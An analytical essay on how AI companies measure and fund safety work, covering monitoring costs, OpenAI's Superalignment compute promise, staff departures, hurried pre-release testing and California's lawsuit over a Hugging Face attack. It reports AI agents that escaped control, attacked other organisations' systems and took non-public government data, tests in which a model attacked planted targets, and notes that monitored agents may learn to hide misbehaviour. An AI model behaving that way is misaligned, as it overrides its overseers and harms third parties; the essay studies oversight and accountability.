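Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to let an agent attempt a task. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored, though the percentage varies between workloads. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this does not mean 20% of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although its own headline says AI companies devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems. The estimate is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research.

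OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Detectors that need little computing power first examine a model's internal activity piece by piece as it produces text. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly capable AI agents, which decide what to do. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and during tests in which the model uses tools. In August, it added a stricter rule for its more powerful Astra model, which it now monitors whenever the model uses tools.

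Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, and monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for any inference it covers. If the company has to monitor 10 units of inference, monitoring adds 2 units, or 2% of the original total. If it has to monitor 50 units, monitoring adds 10 units, or 10%.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would require knowing how much inference OpenAI monitors, how much computing power it uses for research, and how much of that goes to other safety work. Even then, the two figures would cover different activities, because monitoring uses computing power whenever a powerful model is in use, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of its research computing. Anthropic also screens its own agents' actions, and it isn't clear whether the 6% includes any of that screening.

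OpenAI's monitoring bill rises whenever it runs more of its most powerful models, so a doubled bill would probably mean that OpenAI was running twice as much risky work, not that it was being more careful. The 20% estimate excludes the salaries of staff who respond to alerts and the cost of pausing work. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within that period that a serious warning is false.

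### Counting safety staff

Olson writes that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large passenger jet seats about 300. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, so even if all 300 worked there, they would make up less than 6% of its staff. The real share would be smaller because her estimate covers more than one company.

Olson uses this estimate, which she calls rough, to argue that investment in safety roles looks negligible beside the money that goes into more powerful systems. Staffing is weak evidence of spending, because a safety researcher's computing can cost more than their salary. But if the estimate is roughly right, few people at these companies work mainly on safety.

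Safety spending is hard to measure because it is unclear which employees to count. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has 100 alignment researchers, 150 people who test models or prevent misuse, and 250 security engineers. Another 1,000 product engineers spend a tenth of their time on safeguards, the equivalent of 100 full-time jobs.

| Who counts | Full-time jobs | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
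| Alignment researchers only | 100 | 2% |
| Also testing and misuse prevention | 250 | 5% |
| Also security | 500 | 10% |
| Also safeguards built by product engineers | 600 | 12% |

An outsider who counts safety staff by job title will probably miss the product engineers, may miss the security staff, and may include someone with "safety" in their title who mostly handles customer complaints. The companies' own records of how staff spend their time would give a better count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track researchers' time, among other things.

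Headcounts also become less informative as AI agents take over research. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, far outnumbering its human employees. With enough of these agents, a safety team could get much more done without adding people.

### One budget, three percentages

Suppose the imaginary company from the worked example spends its whole safety budget, rounded to $180 million, on computing. It spends $6 billion on computing altogether, half for research and half to serve customers. Its total spending is $18 billion.

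| Total | Amount | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $3 billion | 6% |
| All computing | $6 billion | 3% |
| All spending | $18 billion | 1% |

A press officer could truthfully quote the first percentage and a critic the last. The 1% is too low, however, if it leaves out the salaries of safety staff. If the company employs 200 safety researchers who cost $1 million each, its safety spending is $380 million, or 2.1% of all spending. Total spending includes salaries, so the safety figure has to include them too.

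A rough version of the same calculation is possible for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, took in $16.3 billion in revenue and had an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Its operating expenses were therefore about $17 billion. The next table shows how the result depends on how much of Anthropic's computing went to research, assuming that the 6% from one week in July held for the whole half-year.

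| Research share of computing | Safety computing | Share of all computing | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $134 million | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | $269 million | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 75% | $403 million | 4.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are illustrative and exclude the salaries of Anthropic's safety staff. But they suggest that Anthropic spent hundreds of millions of dollars on safety computing in six months, which is a large sum by the standards of academic research but a small part of its total spending.

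In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or 58%, on computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. That share fell to about 53% in the first half of 2026. If safety work had taken a constant share of computing, its share of total spending would have fallen too.

### Work that uses few chips

The share of compute a company uses for safety understates the work that people do mainly by thinking, reading and talking. Almost no computing power is needed by a biologist who judges whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, a manager who writes the company's safety framework, or an engineer who reviews access rights to a model's files. A company could double the number of people in these jobs without visibly changing that share.

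Safety and capability work both take staff time, but capability work also includes very expensive training runs. Safety's share therefore looks smaller when measured by computing power alone than when measured by staff time.

Automation can inflate the figure. If agents take over safety experiments that people used to run, the company uses more compute for safety even if it does no more safety work. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the part that goes to machines rather than people. Together with the safety share of compute, this would help readers judge whether a company was doing more safety work or had only handed existing work to agents.

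### Growing budgets and shrinking shares

Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 were 3.8 times those of a year earlier. If a company's computing costs grew at that rate while its spending on safety computing tripled, it could truthfully announce that it had tripled its investment in safety, even though safety's share of computing would have fallen from, say, 6% to 4.7%.

Whether that fall matters depends on what the share is measured against. A company that wins more customers needs more chips to serve them, but an experiment on the inside of a model needs about the same amount of computing however many people use the model. A falling share of all computing may therefore reflect only growing sales. A falling share of research computing is more worrying, because it suggests that the company is building capabilities faster than it is expanding its work on understanding and controlling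 them. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about automated research, which could speed up capabilities more than safety. They argue that existing data, mostly scores on capability benchmarks, may not show whether this is happening.

Safety spending can also fall because the work has become cheaper. Anthropic's safety project with nine Claude agents used about $18,000 of computing power, or 0.0006% of the imaginary company's research computing. A safety team that found cheaper methods like these might achieve more even as its share of compute shrank.

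### Spending and risk

In the worked example, each extra $100 million removed half as much risk as the one before, so equal sums can reduce risk by very different amounts. If a company's next model were twice as dangerous, the company could keep the same budget and report the same percentage but leave twice as much risk.

The kind of safety work a company funds matters as much as the amount it spends. If one company spent 6% on making its model follow customers' instructions and another spent 6% on tests that could stop a release, readers could tell little from the percentages about how much each company was willing to sacrifice for outsiders.

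Measures of what safety work achieves are closer to what outsiders want to know than spending figures are. Anthropic reports what share of its agents' actions it screens, how quickly it screens them, and how often it sends a case to a person for review. The screening usually takes seconds, according to Mint. The system that reviews activity afterwards flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about one in 2,000 of those reaches a human.

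The number of cases that monitors flag is also hard to interpret. If it falls, the agents may be behaving better, or they may have become better at hiding what they do. A company could test its monitors by planting examples of bad behaviour and counting how many they catch. That figure would be more useful than the cost of running the monitors, although they might still miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant.

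### What a comparable disclosure would contain

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for measuring how AI companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving computing power away from capability research, and the measurements would help check that companies had done so. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording its owner, chip type, time and data. The company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, classify the jobs, estimate how much capacity stood idle and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then check them.

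In their invented example of such a disclosure, capability research takes 64% of computing power, other research takes 4%, and classifiers that detect misuse take another 4%. Other research therefore makes up 5.9% of the computing power used for research, which is close to Anthropic's figure, but only 4% of the total. Including the misuse classifiers would raise the 4% to 8%.

Unlike Anthropic, Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. A project that was mainly about safety but made the model slightly more capable would presumably count as safety work for Anthropic and as capability work for them. The same company would therefore report a lower safety share under their rule than under Anthropic's.

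*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a similar dividing line and treats activities that need little computing power as negligible. This makes sense for slowing AI down, because such activities use little of what the proposal is meant to limit. The method would need changes before it could measure safety spending, because it leaves out the biologist and the framework's author, which is a serious omission. It also counts some product development as non-capability work, so the non-capability total would not be a safety total.

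A disclosure that let readers compare companies would need at least the following:

- The cost of safety work in dollars, with salaries, computing and outside contracts listed separately, next to the company's total spending for the same period.
- Computing power by use across the whole company, including customers, misuse filters, capability research, safety research and idle chips.
- The rule for work that serves both safety and capability, and the amount of such work, so that readers can apply a different rule.
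- Staff time in full-time jobs for each type of safety work, including the part-time contributions of product engineers.
- Figures for earlier periods under the same definitions, recalculated whenever the company changes them.
- The rates for converting one chip into another, an estimate of the likely error, and descriptions of a random sample of projects. Dean and Larsen suggest about 30, drawn from the non-capability research.
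- An auditor's report that identifies any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.
- Results, such as how much planted misbehaviour the company's monitors caught and which promised tests it finished before release.

Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, and they estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing, the error could exceed the entire 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. Such an audit could expose a company that secretly used most of its chips for capabilities, but it could not confirm that safety work had grown from 4% to 5%.

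A company also needs a reason to report honestly. Dean and Larsen propose putting the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later moving it to financial reports or a law with stronger penalties. Putting it in the framework would add little deterrence, because California's maximum fine is small. Financial reports would deter a listed company more, because its investors can sue over false statements in them.

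## How safety teams gain and lose staff, computing power and influence

A safety team has to get chips, staff and attention from managers with other goals, so even an audited safety budget would not show how much the team can do. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which began in July 2023 with a public promise of computing power and no longer existed by the end of May 2024.

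### How companies decide a safety team's requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI at that time gave its research teams a computing budget that it reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could request extra capacity, called "flex" compute. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the Superalignment team when its requests were denied. Other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew and Murati were both responsible for much more than safety, so they had to weigh each request against the company's other work.

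A quarterly review favours work that shows results within a quarter, but research on controlling future AI systems may have little to show for years. This is another case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's measurement problem. No frontier AI company appears to have published the targets it sets its managers, so outsiders can't tell how much safety counts in them.

Who speaks for the team also matters. Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Jan Leike, was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to secure its share of the chips.

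A safety team with plenty of computing power may still have no say over releases. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of executives. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached safety threshold to a release decision.

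A group that can only advise has more influence if it writes its advice down. A manager who overrules a written warning may have to explain that decision if the model later causes harm and a board, an auditor or a court reads the warning.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. The team therefore needed chips as much as researchers, and OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

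In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. But six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra computing power. One of them said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

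The team had also lost its most powerful supporter, Sutskever. In November 2023 he voted with other directors to fire Altman as chief executive. OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He never came back to work, though he formally remained at the company until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's difficulty in getting chips grew worse after the failed firing, while another said it had existed from the start.

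Leike resigned within days of Sutskever's formal departure. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

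Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that focused much more on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical methods for future ones. Testing current models is also the safety work most likely to help sell them.

There was a reasonable case for the reorganisation, since researchers who work beside the people building a model may notice problems sooner. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasts the new structure with keeping safety researchers isolated, but grants that critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority. Once the team had no separate budget, there was also no figure to compare with the promise.

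On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Windows Central quoted him in *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*.

In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had secured by then to the single problem of controlling superintelligence. It expected many teams to contribute, so the promise never reserved the whole share for the Superalignment team. But it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. Altman's version, by contrast, gave no date for the total computing power and allowed those existing efforts to count toward the share.

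The difference can be large. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and its capacity doubled every year after that. The first two columns of promised units are based on two readings of the original wording, and the last is based on Altman's restatement.

| Year | Total capacity | 20% of 2023 capacity, every year | 20% of 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 20% of each year's capacity |
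|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Second | 200 | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Third | 400 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Fourth | 800 | 20 | 5 | 160 |
| All four | 1,500 | 80 | 20 | 300 |

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to interpret the original promise. It could even have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. Under that interpretation, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver, so a small allocation in 2024 did not break the promise. By then, however, OpenAI had closed the team, which it had called its chief research bet on the problem.

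Altman's version would require the most computing power in this example, but OpenAI could meet it without running any experiments on controlling superintelligence, because product filters, routine tests and monitoring would all count towards the 20%. Windows Central's summary weakened the promise further by changing "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which a company could meet without allocating any computing power.

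Outsiders can't check either version because OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much has gone to safety since, or which work it counts as safety. Without a clear definition, the company can also answer an accusation based on one reading by pointing to another.

The rejected requests fit part of the definition of an override, since safety staff wanted to run experiments and executives refused them the chips. The executives' reasons are less certain, though Leike's complaint about products suggests they were commercial. The November 2023 conflict may also have played a part, but it can't explain the whole shortage if the source is right that the trouble began in the team's first days. OpenAI's records of which projects got the chips instead could settle the question.

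### OpenAI's later safety teams

By late August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including another cofounder, John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership to handle very advanced AI responsibly.

At the end of 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks). The team worried especially about a few companies gaining too much power. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified about the closure in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said the company's focus had shifted from research toward products. OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let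 her continue the work she cared about.

OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, like those Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury later sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict did not decide whether closing safety teams made OpenAI's models more dangerous.

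OpenAI continued to do alignment research and gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent work created by the UK's AI Security Institute. When it announced the grant, OpenAI argued that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that requires frontier models and significant computing power. That is a good reason to have safety researchers inside such companies, but only if those researchers can get the computing power they need.

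In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's account. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outsider to disappear. OpenAI said it dismissed them for violating "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The three said they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

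Their dispute with the company was partly technical. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and monitors can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The researchers said they had warned OpenAI about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that keeping models open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

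The designs are also trade secrets. When Anthropic gave METR's assessors access similar to an employee's, it likewise told its staff not to share model architectures, because of the high risk of leaks. A company can therefore keep secrets for a sincere reason and still stop outsiders from examining a safety problem. The public record does not show whether OpenAI would have fired three equally careless researchers who had raised no objections.

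David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, had led the company's transparency work. He quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run their laboratories like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A nuclear operator needs permission to run its plant, while OpenAI's leaders can overrule their own safety advisers.

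### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon. He said the deal lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Google replied that it still opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Turner objected that those commitments don't bind the company. He disagreed with Google about strategy and ethics, though the contract also brings the company business.

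The evidence on Meta is more about how it handles criticism than about staffing. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and by suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta answered the institute's survey and received credit in the institute's index for publishing a more detailed safety framework.

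The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company did not return the survey, so the institute may have missed staff whose work is not public. At the OpenAI trial, Musk, who founded xAI, was asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. He said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The admission hurt his own company, but denying the risk would have weakened his lawsuit against OpenAI, a competitor, over its move towards profit.

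Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and left in February 2026. On leaving, he warned that the world was in "peril", a much broader concern than budgets or management. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers publicly left OpenAI in the same week.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and was not on a safety team.

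Coxon gave different explanations for the two companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he thought, but believed they must build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

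Neither company immediately responded to reporters, although Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade, as quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. He considered the risk from current models low. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

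Investors are largely missing from these explanations. Leike and Campbell complained about products, Turner about a government contract and Coxon about rivals. Investors can contribute to all three pressures, but employees who worry about a launch seldom see the funding terms that influenced it.

### How employees push back

Employees usually object inside the company first. Before he resigned, Turner gathered support from more than 250 colleagues for a petition and sent Google DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. Neither led to the binding limits he wanted.

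A public letter draws support from other companies and makes it harder to punish any one person. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI employees, launched in July 2026 with over 1,100 signatories, more than a fifth as many people as Anthropic employed two months later. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, so the number of signatories is better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how far employees would go. Amodei published his own call for slower development in September, but the timing doesn't prove that the letter influenced him.

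Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that pressure on AI companies works partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. This gives scarce specialists bargaining power that customers and small shareholders lack.

That power can also work against a safety-minded board. It did so most clearly in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees rebelled and helped Altman return. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

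A safety researcher who quits can speak more freely but loses influence inside the company, where the remaining colleagues may be the ones least inclined to object. A departure does the most good when it changes what people outside the company do. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's posts, aided by calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives.

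The law protects only some of this activity. The Illinois ban on retaliation, for example, might not cover a researcher like Coxon, whose job was to train models rather than manage their risks. Whistleblower laws typically protect people who report to an authority or a designated person inside the company. They give much less protection to someone who discusses a secret design with an outside researcher, or who thinks the safety team should have more chips.

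Until 2024 OpenAI also required departing employees to sign a separation agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or to acknowledge that this ban existed. Under the agreement, OpenAI could take back their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they did either. Employees heard that they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was rewriting its exit paperwork. He also invited former employees to contact him to have their agreements changed. Windows Central later reported that the provision was void.

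Such a clause can deter criticism even if the company never enforces it. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested shares and sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking out. The expected cost of speaking out is then $100,000, and most people would want to avoid even a small risk to their savings. Fear of losing their jobs, their vested equity or both also led Kahn's sources on the 20% promise to insist on anonymity.

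### How much insiders' accounts can prove

Departing employees know things outsiders don't, such as whether a request for chips succeeded. But they are not a representative sample of safety staff. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff, 20 of whom believe that it overrides safety work. If half of these critics and 5% of the other staff leave in a year, critics make up ten of the 14 departures, or 71%.

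Contracts can also hide criticism. If eight of those ten critics stay quiet for fear of losing their shares, the public hears from only two. A journalist who counts public complaints would find few, while one who interviews all 14 former employees in confidence would find that most were unhappy. Neither journalist would learn how many of the original 100 shared the concern, and a show of hands among current staff might not reveal it either if they are waiting to sell their shares.

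Opinions about a company's culture are the most exposed to these distortions. A claim that executives rejected a particular request is more reliable, because its truth doesn't depend on how the speaker feels about the company. The evidence in the Superalignment case is strong in this respect. Six sources agreed that the team received far less than the promised 20%, and Leike, whose name was on the original promise, publicly described a shortage of chips. The sources may have heard some of the same accounts from one another, so they may not be fully independent. But OpenAI did not respond with a figure for the team's actual share, which could have answered their claims.

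Even good accounts often contain small errors. The Mendocino Voice's report of Campbell's testimony dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, about seven months after it ended, and several headlines said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic when he had spent four months. These errors don't discredit the main point, but documents are a better source for dates and amounts.

A speaker's financial interests also matter. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, he kept shares in OpenAI, which might gain from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticised both companies and had pledged to donate his equity by November. His most credible statement is that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, because it weakens his own case. Even so, his four months in pretraining gave him a limited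 view of decisions about safety testing.

Hubinger's reply is valuable for a similar reason. He still works at Anthropic, and two months before its shares went on sale he said publicly that the company had no plan for the problem it considers most dangerous.

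## What happens when safety work would delay training or a release

Every few months Anthropic and its competitors have to decide whether their latest models are safe enough to release. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it decides.

### How OpenAI decides

Testers first measure what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous skill needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

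Testers then check the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the first model the company rated Critical, refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the work. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

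OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's top executives make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but careful people could disagree about whether a refusal rate of 91.5% is sufficient. An executive who is anxious to launch can judge that it is without breaking any rule.

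Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has moved some of these checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) promises a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company says its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it has not promised that all of them will be.

### What a week of testing is worth

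Suppose a week of extra testing has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause a serious accident one time in five. The testing lowers the risk of an accident by one percentage point. The imaginary company in the worked example would pay $5 billion after an accident, so the testing is worth $50 million to it. If a week's delay costs $70 million, the cautious estimate for a company growing like Anthropic, it will skip the testing. But the accident would cause $50 billion of harm in total, so the testing is worth $500 million to society.

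At these prices, the company runs a week-long test only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points, while society benefits from the test if it lowers the risk by at least 0.14 points. Commercial pressure should therefore mostly lead companies to skip tests of middling value. A company may run the most important tests but skip many others that outsiders would want.

A company can reduce the delay from testing by starting early, on unfinished versions of the model. But later training may change how the model behaves, so some tests have to wait until the final version is ready, close to the launch date.

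Delay can also harm people outside the company. A model that finds security flaws helps the people who repair them, and OpenAI has argued more generally that broad release makes society more resilient. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared this to car safety, which improved through better roads and seat belt laws while people kept driving. The argument is reasonable for defensive tools, which OpenAI can give to selected defenders first, but it is weaker as a case for releasing everything quickly, which also earns the most money.

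### Reports of hurried tests in 2024 and 2025

The best-known account of a rushed test concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet the launch date by rushing through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, which they finished in about a week. According to the report, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

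OpenAI also said, in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, that more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. Both accounts can be true, because the outsiders were attacking successive versions to find faults, while the hurried week was for the formal tests that would decide whether the model was too dangerous to release. Months of outside testing can't fully replace those formal tests.

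If the Post's sources are right, this comes close to an override, since the company's own new procedure called for the tests and the launch date determined how long they took. But the team completed them. To establish an override, we would need to know what the staff would have done with more time, or which planned checks they dropped. The Decoder reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has since alleged in a lawsuit that Altman cut short GPT-4o's safety testing. His allegation adds little to the Post's account unless he has separate evidence.

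In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, when they once had months, and that some of the people involved blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had tested the models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. That month it also revised its framework to add evaluations it could run more often, because, it said, it was now improving models more frequently.

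Automation can plausibly shorten safety testing when a computer can run and mark the tests. A thousand biology exam questions may take an afternoon. Automation helps much less when an expert has to spend days trying to get a dangerous answer from a model, or when an outside group has to learn how an unfamiliar system works. A shorter testing period is therefore a warning sign, but the number of hours experts spent on each model would be better evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have published those hours.

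Both reports suggest that the pressure came more from rivals than from shareholders. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. Neither report links a shortened test to a funding round, though investors may have cared which company launched first.

### California's complaint

The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models and lasted about two and a half days. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, treats the attack as the foreseeable result of how OpenAI tests its models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

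Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

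Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments while assuring the public that it kept those experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened. Bonta treats this as evidence of alarming gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

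If OpenAI ignored the signs to keep a project on schedule, it may have been putting speed first. Missing them would instead point to a monitoring problem, which could have come from stinginess, haste or simple error. Bonta also cites a June incident in which OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. His claim that the attack was foreseeable would be much stronger if OpenAI knew about that incident before July.

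Bonta and his office have described the 80 incidents in different ways. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". In a press statement, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has also written of "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A loss of control can be much less serious than an attack. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so outsiders can't tell how many were trivial.

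#### Evidence of a commercial motive

Bonta alleges a motive in paragraphs 4 and 8 of the complaint. In paragraph 4 he blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and in paragraph 8 he says that OpenAI has done so "time and again". He does not cite a launch date, a revenue target, a message from an executive or a safety measure that someone rejected because it would take too long in either paragraph.

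Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing "aggressively" despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If he can name the policies and the decisions, this would establish that OpenAI broke its rules, but not why. The removal of safeguards during tests has an innocent explanation, since a tester who wants to know how well a model can hack has to let it try. In the ninth paragraph, he quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI. They are good witnesses to the fear inside the company, but the quotation doesn't mention money.

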